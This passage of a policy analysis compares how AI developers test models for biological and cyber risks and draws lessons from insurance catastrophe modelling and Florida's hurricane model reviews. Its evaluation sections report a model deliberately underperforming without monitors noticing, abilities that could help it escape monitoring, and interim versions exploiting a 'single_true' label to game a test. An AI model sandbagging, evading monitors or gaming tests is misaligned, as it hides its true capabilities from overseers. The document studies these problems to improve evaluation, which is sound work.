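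The cyber section of OpenAI's report shows how much the effort put into a test can affect the result. Irregular, an outside security company, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware, without access to the public internet. The model solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own staff gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents, which are extra copies working in parallel, and let it run for much longer. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had one for the official release. A reader who saw only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that the model was not at the Critical threshold, and a developer that stopped the browser test after a day would have reported a failure.

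Thresholds look easier to deal with when readers understand what a score means, since they can then ignore a company's threshold and apply their own. For virology, OpenAI uses 31 per cent, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. An analyst who preferred the average expert could use 22 per cent. Scores are harder to interpret on one of OpenAI's design tests, in which the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, well below the threshold of 0.60, but a reader has no way to check that danger begins anywhere near 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting it was difficult.

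### Changing tests and changing models

The tests do not last long. In the same report, OpenAI retired two of its three design tests and introduced three new ones. It is also considering dropping two of the four laboratory tests, because models may be scoring too close to the maximum. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests added in the next report, in November. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. That test draws on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which keeps the model from simply remembering the answers. Such improvements are welcome, but each replacement interrupts the trend in results. OpenAI did report the two retired tests one last time, which gives analysts some overlap between the old and new tests.

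Old scores can also change. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. A trend assembled from successive reports could therefore differ from the one in the latest report. One model's results sometimes stand in for another's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* report treats most of that model's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI tested the Pro version separately where it thought the extra power could matter.

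A model can even change while an outsider is testing it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests in the screening-evasion test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated variant on 6 November that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Testing improved the product here, which is what it is for. But "refuses 2 per cent" and "refuses 100 per cent" were both accurate descriptions of GPT-6.2 Astra within a fortnight, and a national record would need to say which variant each figure described. (With all its public safeguards on, the model refused every request throughout.)

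A company's choice of which results to publish can shape the picture as much as any of this. GPT-6 Astra set a record on SecureBio's virology test, but it scored 61.6 per cent on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge, down from 67.6 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI published both results. Had it published only one, readers would have seen only the progress or only the decline. Unless a company has announced its tests in advance, readers cannot correct for results it leaves out, or even know that they exist.

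Companies also decide which results can affect their conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological tests used to assess the High and Critical thresholds from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results bear on the decision, but it also means that a worrying score on an informational test need not change the conclusion.

Reviews of disclosure suggest that the leading companies' detailed reports are atypical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers have adopted system cards and similar documents unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. It sorts the field's problems into three groups: a lack of scientific agreement, a mismatch with established risk management, and poor practice where the right practice is already known. The differences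 above seem to fall mostly into the first and third. Nobody knows which score makes a model dangerous, and more reporting won't settle that, but developers already know how to report the number of attempts a model had.

### Reasons to look safe, capable or cautious

A developer has reasons to look safe. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to pay for safeguards, may have to delay the release and may lose customers whose legitimate requests the safeguards block. The company can keep its test results below the threshold without falsifying them by trying less hard to elicit a dangerous ability. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements face a similar temptation.

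But developers also want to look capable, and in biology the two aims conflict. Drug companies would pay for the same knowledge that could help an attacker troubleshoot an experiment. Anthropic promotes Claude Fable 5.2 as setting "a new bar" in the sciences and offers Mythos to approved biomedical researchers. A company with such customers has some reason to publish high biology scores. This may partly offset the temptation to underreport, though it would be rash to assume that the two cancel out.

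The third possibility is to treat a model as dangerous before the evidence is definitive. OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT agent* report treated that product as High in biology without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic likewise called its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 precautionary. This approach is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. It can also benefit the company, which no longer has to prove that its model is safe and may gain a reputation for both responsibility and technical power.

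Early caution has drawbacks, too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. This also shuts out ordinary researchers. Two companies with equally capable models could weigh this drawback against the risk of misuse differently and declare the same threshold crossed a year apart. The date of a declaration therefore shows when a company lost confidence that its model was below the threshold, which may be well before the model crossed it.

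Early declarations also affect what developers measure next. Because Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having reached CB-1, its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 concentrates on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR points out. That is the right priority for deciding on new safeguards, but a national analyst would also want to know how much more dangerous models have become when novices use them. Evidence on that could become scarcer while the danger grows.

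Labeling a model cautiously does little if the developer still lets anyone download it. Users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, so the score without refusal training matters most. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that lag holds in biology, a closed model's score today is a rough forecast of what downloadable models could do within a year. That forecast might be more useful to a government than a precise ranking of two closed models.

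### When a model recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that the model performs as well as it can. The Singapore Consensus makes it a research priority to develop tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Such a model might look safer than it is, either by underperforming on tests of harmful abilities, known as sandbagging, or by behaving better than usual on tests of its conduct.

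In trials where staff pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded that the model has abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but did not test whether the model would succeed. Neither result shows that the model held back in the biology tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this question, headed "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

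Sandbagging would be harder to correct for than refusals. An analyst can count refusals and work out a range, as with the virology test, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. The size of the error could also vary between models. A developer's model that is better at spotting tests could score lower than a rival's while being more dangerous.

Comparing versions of the same model is a partial check on whether it is hiding its ability. On the protein test, the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a version without refusal training scored 0.35. On a test about which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the other scored 0.45. If the ordinary version had been hiding its ability, one might expect it to do clearly worse on both tests. The results are only weak evidence that it wasn't, because both versions could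 have been hiding their ability.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Several of the gaps above would close if developers reported the same details about each test. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a six-part standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. The table applies the six parts to OpenAI's written account of the virology test.

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI reports |
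|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat: the ability tested, why it matters for an attack and which score would be significant | Laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI believes is a main obstacle for novices; 31% as the threshold |
| Construction and scoring: number and type of questions, who wrote and checked them, how answers are marked | 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists; credit only for a fully correct answer |
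| Elicitation: exact version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and effort | A model trained to refuse some requests; only a general statement about prompts and tools |
| Performance: summary scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Two scores, with refusals counted in different ways; number of runs not stated |
| Human or other baseline: who took part and how they did | 36 virology experts, with their average and the score at the 78th percentile |
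| Interpretation: what the company concludes and what evidence would have changed its mind | Treated as High on the strength of three tests out of four; laboratory studies with people might change this |

By this reading, OpenAI does well on the test itself and the human comparison, and worst on elicitation. Unfortunately, elicitation is also the hardest part for a national analyst to reconstruct from outside. Only OpenAI knows how it prompted its model, although a reader can look up how SecureBio wrote its questions.

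STREAM makes reports easier to judge, but it does not make their results equivalent. Two developers could follow every item and still test different abilities, set different thresholds and put in different amounts of effort. The reader would then know that the scores weren't comparable, and roughly why. That is an improvement on the present, when identical scores can come from different test conditions without the reader knowing. A reporting standard also has little effect on tests that a company ran and chose not to report.

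### What a confidential report would solve

Developers reply that some details are too dangerous to publish, and they have a point. To check its safeguards, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It left them out of the public report because they could help someone plan an attack, but it has shown them to selected outside reviewers. It also publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, which contains details that attackers could use.

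A government that received this material in confidence could check things that public readers can't, such as whether two companies had planned for the same pathogen and the same kind of attacker, or whether both had overlooked one. It could also read the test transcripts, which sometimes contain information that the scores don't. In one of OpenAI's retired design tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim versions worked out that only one would, because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts, and the discovery contributed to its decision to drop the test.

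Confidentiality would not help with abilities that nobody elicited, or with a model that held back. It also would not make OpenAI's laboratory questions equivalent to Anthropic's planning tasks. To get equivalent results, a government would have to decide in advance on the test, the tools, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals.

Much of the information missing from the public reports isn't dangerous. An attacker would gain nothing from learning how many times a model took the virology test, which tools it had or how many questions it refused, so companies could publish all of that now. The answers to individual questions are more sensitive, but a government could collect them without releasing them. With each model's result on each of the 322 questions, an analyst could compare Claude and GPT on only the questions both had answered. Refusals would then no longer affect the ranking,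 at least for those questions.

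## Missing and inconsistent building data in catastrophe models

Property insurers have worked with incomplete records for decades. To run a catastrophe model, an insurer supplies a file of exposure data, usually with one row per building. A complete row gives the building's location, construction (such as timber or masonry), occupancy (what people use it for), year of construction, height and replacement value (the full cost of rebuilding it). The model uses the location to calculate the wind speed or shaking at the site. It then uses the construction, occupancy, age and height to select a vulnerability function, which converts the wind speed or shaking into damage.

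### How each field goes wrong

If an insurer knows only a building's postcode, the model places the building at the postcode's centre, where the wind may be different. The error is worse when a policy covers many buildings but lists only one address. AIR Worldwide (2005), a modelling firm now part of Verisk, studied data from insurers with more than half of the US property market and found many such policies, typically listing the headquarters or billing address. A chain of seaside hotels could therefore enter the model as one large building in an inland city.

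Most of the companies lacked data on construction, occupancy or both for more than a third of their policies. That matters because light metal buildings are more than three times as vulnerable to hurricane winds as reinforced concrete ones. Insurers that do record construction may use different codes. AIR Worldwide's *Location basic building fields* lists eleven coding schemes and recommends translating the others into AIR's own before importing the data.

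A field can also be filled in but too vague to help the model much. Davis (2010), in *Additional Exposure Data and its Impact on Loss Expectations*, describes a portfolio of Texas businesses in which nearly every building had an occupancy code, but many of the codes meant only "General Commercial". A bank and a car repair shop could share that code and both have the same concrete walls, but the repair shop has far more openings where wind can enter. Davis also examined a nationwide portfolio of US homes in which height was missing altogether. The year of construction matters because it indicates which building code applied.

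Replacement value is often the least accurate field. AIR's specialists judged that it was significantly too low for nine in ten of the commercial properties they analysed. Individual insurers' average values ranged from 20 to 80 per cent of the engineering estimates. Some insurers don't update values as building costs rise, and others enter the policy limit instead of the value. Davis (2009), in *The Impact of Poor Exposure Data on Catastrophe Analyses*, gives the example of a $100 million property with a $50 million limit. If a storm destroys a quarter of it, the loss is $25 million, but a model that uses the limit as the value calculates a loss of $12.5 million.

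Some of these errors are deliberate. In Naik's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), Karen Clark, who ran AIR in 2005, still calls the quality of commercial data astonishingly poor, and points out that higher reported property values mean higher modelled losses and probably higher premiums. A business that understates its property values may therefore pay less, much as a developer that tests its model half-heartedly may avoid the cost of safeguards.

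### What went wrong in Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast in August 2005 and caused more than $41 billion of insured property damage, according to PropertyCasualty360's *5 major changes in P&C insurance since Hurricane Katrina* (2015). Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models* (2005) quotes a Swiss Re board member who said that modelled losses were "significantly smaller" than actual ones. The same was true of the insurer Chubb, which lost $511 million.

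The best-known data error involved casinos on floating barges in Biloxi, Mississippi. Insurers often entered them as normal buildings, as AIR's Jayanta Guin recalls in Business Insurance's *Historic storm helped improve, promote catastrophe models*. Katrina's storm surge, which exceeded 25 feet in parts of coastal Mississippi, badly damaged the casinos. Entering them correctly might not have been enough, however. An insurance executive quoted in BestWire's *Commercial Market Reassessed, Remains Strong Following Katrina* (2010) said that underwriters understood the risk but trusted the models and the engineering too much. Engineers had designed many of the floating casinos for surges of only 12 to 16 feet.

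Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the overall gap came from bad data. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), another modelling firm, called insurers' data "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded", but a firm that sells models has an obvious reason to blame its customers' data. The models themselves overestimated the levees around New Orleans, didn't fully account for storm surge and missed many claims for lost business. Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm* describes hotels with little damage that claimed large sums because the whole region had shut down.

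*Catastrophe Modeling* (Cleary, 2006), a presentation from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, offers evidence on both sides. RMS's next model raised the average annual hurricane loss on commercial property by 120 per cent by changing vulnerability, storm frequency and the allowance for price rises after a disaster, without any correction to insurers' data. But modelled losses for individual companies had differed from actual claims even more than the estimates for the whole industry, which used the modellers' own property databases. That suggests that the companies' data were part of the problem, although results for single companies would vary more in any case.

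### Formats, address matching and defaults

The first fix is a common data format. The Open Exposure Data standard lets an insurer prepare one file for models from different developers. Oasis LMF's *OED* describes more than 200 possible fields for each location, but only ten are compulsory: three reference numbers, the country, the currency, the perils covered and four values. A file can therefore meet the minimum without a street address, a construction type or a year of construction. The standard makes records easier to combine, but it doesn't ensure that anyone collects these details.

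Address matching can fill some of the gaps by converting an address into coordinates and looking the building up in a property database. *Data Quality as an Underwriting Differentiator* (Shreeve, 2021) describes an RMS database of more than 107 million US properties that insurers can use to check, complete or overwrite their own records. However, Davis rates site surveys as the most reliable source and warns that the quality of county tax records varies from place to place. A headquarters address would also match, even if the insured buildings were somewhere else.

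The model uses a default for fields that are still empty. Verisk's *Unknown construction codes* explains that the company's software gives a building of unknown construction an average of the damage functions for known types, weighted by the mix of buildings in the state. This lets the calculation continue, but Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) warns that the results show no extra uncertainty when an estimate replaces a missing fact.

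Suppose an insurer has a $1 billion portfolio and doesn't know whether the buildings in $400 million of it are timber or masonry. A storm destroys 8 per cent of the value of timber buildings and 3 per cent of the value of masonry ones. A default assumption of half timber and half masonry gives an estimated loss of $22 million on the unknown buildings, with $16 million from timber and $6 million from masonry. The loss would be $32 million if they were all timber and $12 million if they were all masonry.

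The even mix can be biased, even though it lies halfway between the extremes, because building data are seldom missing at random. Owners of masonry buildings have a reason to report the construction, since it may lower their premium, while owners of timber buildings may prefer to leave it blank. Suppose the whole portfolio is half timber and half masonry, and construction is missing twice as often for timber buildings. The unknown part then contains $267 million of timber and $133 million of masonry.

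| Assumption about the unknown $400 million | Share of timber | Loss ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All masonry | 0% | 12.0 |
| Same mix as the buildings with records | 39% | 19.8 |
| Even default mix | 50% | 22.0 |
| True mix in this example | 67% | 25.3 |
| All timber | 100% | 32.0 |

An analyst who copied the mix from the completed records would do worse than one who assumed half and half, because timber buildings are more common among the missing records. Vague data can also bias modelled losses upward. When Davis replaced the vague codes in the Texas portfolio with specific ones, modelled losses fell.

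Insurers' assumptions about buildings can affect modelled losses as much as the buildings themselves. *Catastrophe Model Implementation Uncertainty* (2015), by the reinsurer TransRe, applied ten large Chinese insurers' assumptions about construction and height to one set of Chinese property data. The highest modelled typhoon losses were more than double the lowest. For one layer of reinsurance, the calculated price ranged from 5 to 14 per cent of the cover. TransRe thought the buildings these companies actually insured were unlikely to vary that much, since all ten had large national portfolios.

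### Quality scores, sensitivity runs and loadings

A data quality score indicates how far a user can trust a file. The version from RMS, now Moody's RMS, covers completeness (how much data is present) and accuracy (whether it is right). It gives more weight to gaps that affect the modelled loss, so in a hurricane model a vague address on the Florida coast lowers the score more than one inland. The firm's *Getting Ahead of the Curve on Data Quality* (2023) describes complete but inaccurate data as the most dangerous kind, and notes that an insurer can easily improve completeness at the expense of accuracy. A score that rewards completeness therefore gives insurers a reason to fill in fields even when they lack accurate data.

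In a sensitivity run, the analyst changes an uncertain field and runs the model again. The $12 million and $32 million in the example came from two such runs. Sensitivity runs also help an insurer decide which data are worth collecting. In *Data Quality*, Lienau (2009) describes a company whose commercial hurricane losses would have changed greatly with better occupancy data. But its largest overall losses came mainly from earthquakes affecting homes in California.

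The last repair is a loading, an addition to the price to cover uncertainty. Lienau, also of Guy Carpenter, told insurers that reinsurers may surcharge them for poor data or assume the worst case for unknown buildings. In the example, a reinsurer that assumed all the unknown buildings were timber would add $10 million to its loss estimate. The insurer could remove some of that by finding out what the buildings were made of. An average default creates the opposite incentive, because an insurer that suspects its unknown buildings are timber does better not to find out. Lienau lists the risk of a higher estimated maximum loss among the drawbacks of better data.

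### How much better data change the result

Most published measurements come from firms that sell data repair, so they may overrepresent striking cases. According to Insurance Journal (2009), RMS worked on 39 earthquake and hurricane portfolios and reported that better data had changed modelled losses by as much as 30 per cent, and by more for individual accounts.

Moody's RMS's *Data Enhancement* (2023) describes an account worth about $900 million with 60 locations. The data scored 3.7 out of 5, below the minimum set by the insurer, Tokio Marine America. Analysts then filled in missing addresses and building details and corrected negative values for business interruption. The total insured value rose by 22 per cent, but the average annual loss fell by 12 per cent. The modelled windstorm loss fell by 68 per cent at the location with the second-highest value and rose by 22 per cent at the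 location with the sixth-highest. The work took about six and a half hours.

Errors at different sites partly cancelled out, so the total was much less wrong than the figures for some sites. The errors would not have cancelled out in a ranking of the sites.

There is less independent evidence. In *Epistemic uncertainty in catastrophe models*, Born, Dumm and Johnson (2023) modelled 34 buildings on a university campus in Northridge, California, as they stood at the time of the 1994 earthquake. They varied the information the model was given about location, height and construction, and concluded that accurate information on some inputs, such as whether a building is all steel, is critical.

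### Records, defaults and grades for AI tests

A government could start with a common record for each AI test result. STREAM already proposes what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, but the insurance standard, with its ten compulsory fields, shows the danger of setting the minimum too low. The compulsory fields should cover details that can change the result, such as which tools the model had and how refusals were treated. The government should reject vague entries such as "standard tools", which would be the equivalent of "General Commercial" in building data.

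It would also need a rule for tests that a developer did not run. Suppose three developers report scores of 40, 50 and 60 per cent on a dangerous-capability test and a fourth reports nothing. If the government fills the gap with the average, 50, the fourth developer is better off not running the test if it expects to score 58. If the government uses 60 instead, that developer has a reason to run it.

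That conservative value suits a decision about safeguards better than a ranking of hazards. If analysts assumed the worst wherever evidence was missing, the least-studied hazards could rise to the top of the ranking. The record should therefore mark assumed values, so that analysts can produce the ranking with and without them.

The government could publish a quality grade for each estimate even when it kept the scores secret. A minister would then know, for example, that the estimate for biological weapons came from direct tests and the one for chemical weapons came mostly from biological tests. The grade would need to cover accuracy as well as completeness, so someone outside the company would have to repeat a sample of the tests. Even then, a model that deliberately underperformed could have a complete record and a good grade but a misleading score.

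Insurers may add loadings for uncertainty about AI before governments do. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that current tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether it could fail for many customers at once. Its report focused on Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected partners could use. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the argument that, if independent evaluators can't test such models, insurers will price uncertainty instead of risk, usually through higher premiums, narrower cover or both. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, told Global Reinsurance that these loadings would raise costs for everyone and slow the market's development.

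This is a prediction, and neither account of the report gives a figure for the extra cost. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its findings, so the model was not entirely closed to outsiders. Gallagher Re is more concerned with ordinary business failures, such as false answers and inconsistent decisions, than with mass harm. Still, a government, which has no premium to raise, could create the same incentive by requiring stricter safeguards for a model until outsiders had tested it.

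### Why an AI model is harder to inspect

An inspector can see whether a building is timber or masonry, and a second inspector will almost certainly agree, but no inspection can settle what an AI model would do with better tools or another week of attempts. The conservative default is also weaker for AI. In the example, "all timber" is a true worst case because the damage rate for timber is given. An untested AI model might be more capable than every model developers have tested, so the highest known score is not an upper limit.

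Insurers also broadly agree on which data fields matter, partly because they have learned from claims. Rollins (2009), in *What Have the Catastrophe Modeling Firms Learned About Hurricane Modeling Since Katrina?*, attributes about 15 to 20 per cent of losses in the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes to damage to pool enclosures, the structures many Floridians build around their swimming pools. After Katrina, RMS recalibrated its model with $25 billion of claims data, according to Nacif in *The final blow*.

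AI analysts have no data comparable to insurance claims. They disagree about whether a model's factual knowledge, its help with failed experiments or its ability to plan a whole attack best indicates how dangerous it is. A record format agreed today could easily leave out something as important as pool enclosures, and analysts might not notice the gap until after a serious incident.

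## Florida's review of competing hurricane models

Two hurricane models can estimate different losses for the same house, so even insurers with perfect building data would not know what a hurricane could cost. Florida has had to deal with this since insurers adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew. An insurer free to choose any model could justify a wide range of premiums, so in 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel that decides which models insurers may use to support the rates they charge homeowners. One of its purposes under state law (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*) is to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals".

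The Commission has twelve seats, for state officials, actuaries and university experts in fields such as meteorology and structural engineering. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists five as vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics. A separate Professional Team of eleven specialists does the detailed checking. It includes people from both fields but doesn't vote.

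### One model's route to acceptance

The Commission publishes new standards every odd-numbered year, in six groups: general matters, meteorology, statistics, vulnerability, actuarial methods and software. A modelling firm that wants acceptance must explain, with evidence, how its model meets each standard. The Professional Team checks the submission for deficiencies, and the review ends if the firm does not correct them on time.

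Moody's, which now owns RMS, submitted version 25.0 of its North Atlantic hurricane models for this review under the 2023 standards. The firm received a list of deficiencies on 3 January 2025, and the Commission's Professional Team visited it from 3 to 6 March, according to the *Professional Team Report* (2025). The visit let the team examine trade secrets that the firm would not put in a public filing. The Commission accepted the model on 12 June, as Mixides (2025) reports in *Moody’s releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*.

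Some reviews take longer. The *Professional Team Report* (2023) on a model from Karen Clark & Company (KCC) records a visit at the end of January and a further review on 2 May. When the team finds a problem, it may respond to the firm's proposed correction but may not tell the firm how to fix the problem. This helps keep the reviewers from checking their own work.

Commission members first discuss trade secrets in a closed session. The firm hands out numbered paper copies of its slides and collects them before anyone leaves the room. In a public session, the firm then explains how its model meets the standards, and the members vote. The Commission does not accept a model that fails even one standard, though the firm has 30 days to appeal.

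Acceptance is temporary, and models accepted in the current round will need a new review before November 2029. Firms had until the start of November 2026 to enter this round, which has on-site visits from January to April 2027 and votes from May to July. Smaller changes to an accepted model get a quicker check. Eight days after the Commission accepted its model, Moody's asked for approval of an updated software platform. The acting chair consulted two team members and agreed that the platform appeared "functionally equivalent" to the accepted one, and the Commission confirmed this by letter. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for deciding when an updated model counts as a new one, and would have to use it far more often.

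### The same houses in seven models

The standard forms are the part of the process most useful for a national risk picture. On one form, every firm reports the loss cost (the average annual loss per dollar of insured value) in each Florida ZIP code for timber-frame, masonry and mobile homes, with no deductible. Other forms use exposure data from the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reinsures the state's home insurers. Because every firm models the same property, differences in results must come from the models or from how the firms ran them.

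The completed forms are mostly public, so outsiders can compare them. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, a Federal Reserve working paper (Heitfield, 2026), compares them for the seven accepted models in 560 ZIP codes that are home to about three-quarters of the state's population. The table gives the standard deviation of the seven estimates as a percentage of their average.

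| Spread among the seven models | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ZIP code with the least spread | 10% | 15% |
| Median ZIP code | 34% | 29% |
| Average ZIP code | 34% | 31% |
| ZIP code with the most spread | 70% | 62% |

In 2021 the average loss cost was about 0.43 cents per dollar, or $1,275 a year for a $300,000 house. If the standard deviation is 31 per cent of that average, estimates within one standard deviation range from about $880 to $1,670. With seven models, the highest estimate would probably be more than twice the lowest.

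The models broadly agree on which ZIP codes are riskier, but in some, losses rise steeply from north to south, while in others they are much higher on the coast than inland. The lowest estimates for ZIP codes in the riskiest quarter are similar to the average estimates for those in the next quarter. The models are therefore more useful for separating high-risk places from low-risk ones than for ranking places with similar risk.

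Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to modellers' judgement, because all seven firms had much the same data. They all use the US government's record of Atlantic storms, which goes back to the 1850s, but some give less weight to older storms because the climate has changed. The firms also make different assumptions about the wind at a particular house, the damage it does and the cost of repairs when a whole region needs builders at once.

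Heitfield compares average losses, not 1-in-100-year losses. The Commission has a separate form for probable maximum loss, the loss a model estimates for a chosen return period. RMS (2023) and Karen Clark & Company, in *KCC US Hurricane Reference Model Version 4.0* (2023), both filed under the 2021 standards, so an analyst can compare their answers form by form. The models may well differ more on the 1-in-100-year loss than on the average. A record of about 170 years should contain only one or two years that bad, so modellers must rely more on assumptions.

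### What acceptance certifies

All seven models were officially "accurate and reliable" despite giving such different answers, because of how the Commission defines those words. A model is accurate if it meets the standards, and the Commission states that accuracy "cannot necessarily" mean conforming exactly to known facts. A model is reliable if it gives statistically similar results when rerun, without any inherent or known bias.

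The standards require firms to show that their models can reproduce losses from past hurricanes, and one form compares the results with real claims from Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. But the Commission reviews each model separately and does not try to reconcile them, so it decides which models insurers may use without settling how large the risk is.

Acceptance also covers only a named version of the model, with specified settings, for residential property in Florida. It does not show that an insurer's building data are correct, and a firm needs separate permission to use its own model to set its capital.

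The standards can even rule out a view that the modeller prefers. RMS submitted a version based on its forecast of hurricane activity over the next five years, which was higher than the historical average because storms had become more frequent and intense since 1995. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reports that the firm withdrew it because it did not fit the regulatory standards. The Commission then certified a version based on the average number of hurricanes since 1900. Moody's RMS still describes a five-year view as its default. An insurer could therefore use one storm frequency to set premiums and another to decide how much reinsurance to buy. Both may be defensible, but anyone who adds up insurers' figures needs to know which frequency each figure is based on.

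### When a model disagrees with its predecessor

A new version of a model can differ from the old one as much as rival models differ. RMS had already raised its loss estimates sharply after Hurricane Katrina. In 2011 it made another major revision, largely because it had concluded that hurricane winds weaken more slowly over land than its earlier model assumed. Modelled losses rose for many insurers and roughly doubled for some, with some of the largest increases inland, even though the houses' actual exposure had not changed.

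Insurers could see this by running both versions on the same portfolio. Without a fixed portfolio, the effect of a revision is easy to misread. Guy Carpenter (2024) found that a later RMS update tended to raise insurers' modeled losses by more than RMS had indicated. RMS had changed its database of insured property at the same time as the model, and the new database assumed a larger share of newer, better-built homes. Most insurers' portfolios had not changed in this way.

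If the new model raises estimated losses by 20 per cent on any given set of houses, while newer homes in the database lower them by 10 per cent, the modeller reports an increase of 8 per cent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). But an insurer with the same houses as before sees an increase of 20 per cent. A government that tracked AI risk could mix up the two effects in the same way if it updated its method and its list of AI models in the same year. To separate them, it would need to run the old method on the new list at least once.

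### Choose, adjust, show the range or blend

An insurer faced with several credible models can choose one. This is easy to audit, but it gives the insurer a reason to choose the model that suits it best, such as the one that predicts the highest losses if it wants permission to charge more. Heitfield found that premiums were higher where the models differed more, after allowing for expected losses, house prices and several other factors. If the models had differed by a tenth less in 2021, a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90 a year. The data can't show whether insurers were picking convenient models or charging more because they were unsure of the risk.

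Florida has a partial defence against insurers choosing whichever hurricane model is convenient. The state's insurance regulator funded a public model, run by a university team, and remains the model's main client, according to Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (2025). In Heitfield's theoretical analysis, a wider spread among firms' models does not affect premiums if the regulator caps premiums using its own estimate and the cap is low enough to bind. The regulator's estimate could still be wrong. A government with its own AI risk model would depend less on the method a developer preferred, which would usually be the one that gave the lowest risk estimate.

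Florida does not allow insurers to adjust an accepted model's results in a rate filing, for example by adding a percentage for a type of damage that the model leaves out. Such an adjustment may be sensible when the insurer knows its own claims well, but it could also undo the effect of the review.

A third option is to show the range of the models' results. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) runs several models on the properties it insures, and its board considers the results when it buys reinsurance. A range is the most honest summary of the disagreement, but the board still has to choose one figure because TWIA must have enough funding for a 1-in-100-year season.

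The last option is to average two or more models, which a 2023 Florida law allows property insurers to do, according to Insurance Journal. Averaging weakens the incentive to pick the most convenient model, although an insurer that can choose which models to average can still favor convenient ones somewhat.

### Two ways to average

There is more than one way to average two exceedance curves. For example, two models might estimate the probability that a state's hurricane losses in a year will exceed *x* billion dollars. For large *x*, model A gives a probability of (1/*x*)² and model B gives (1.8/*x*)². Setting each probability to 1 per cent gives the 1-in-100-year loss, which is $10 billion for A and $18 billion for B.

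One method fixes the probability and averages the losses. At 1 per cent, the models' losses of $10 billion and $18 billion average $14 billion. The other method fixes the loss and averages the probabilities. The models' probabilities of a loss above *x* billion dollars are 1/*x*² and 3.24/*x*², which average 2.12/*x*². This equals 1 per cent when *x*² is 212, so the 1-in-100-year loss is about $14.6 billion.

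| | Model A | Model B | Averaging losses | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1-in-100-year loss ($bn) | 10 | 18 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Yearly chance of losing more than $18bn | 0.31% | 1.00% | 0.60% | 0.65% |

The two methods give similar results here because the curves have the same shape and are fairly close together. If B's 1-in-100-year loss were $50 billion, averaging losses would give $30 billion and averaging probabilities would give about $36 billion.

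The choice between averaging losses and averaging probabilities matters much more when the models disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. Suppose the only possible event always costs $20 billion. Model C gives it a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent and model D gives it 3 per cent. The 1-in-100-year loss is zero in C, because the event is rarer than that, and $20 billion in D. Averaging the losses gives $10 billion, which is impossible in both models. Averaging the probabilities gives a 1.75 per cent yearly chance of losing $20 billion, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $20 billion.

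Averaging probabilities is the right calculation for someone who thinks the models are equally likely to be correct, so it seems the better default for rare catastrophes, including those involving AI. Averaging losses can still be a reasonable way to smooth out small differences between similar models. Both methods give the same average annual loss, so an analyst who reports only that figure doesn't have to choose between them.

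Either method also needs weights. Equal weights can still favour one modelling approach, because if three of five models are variations on it, it gets 60 per cent of the total weight.

### Errors that models share

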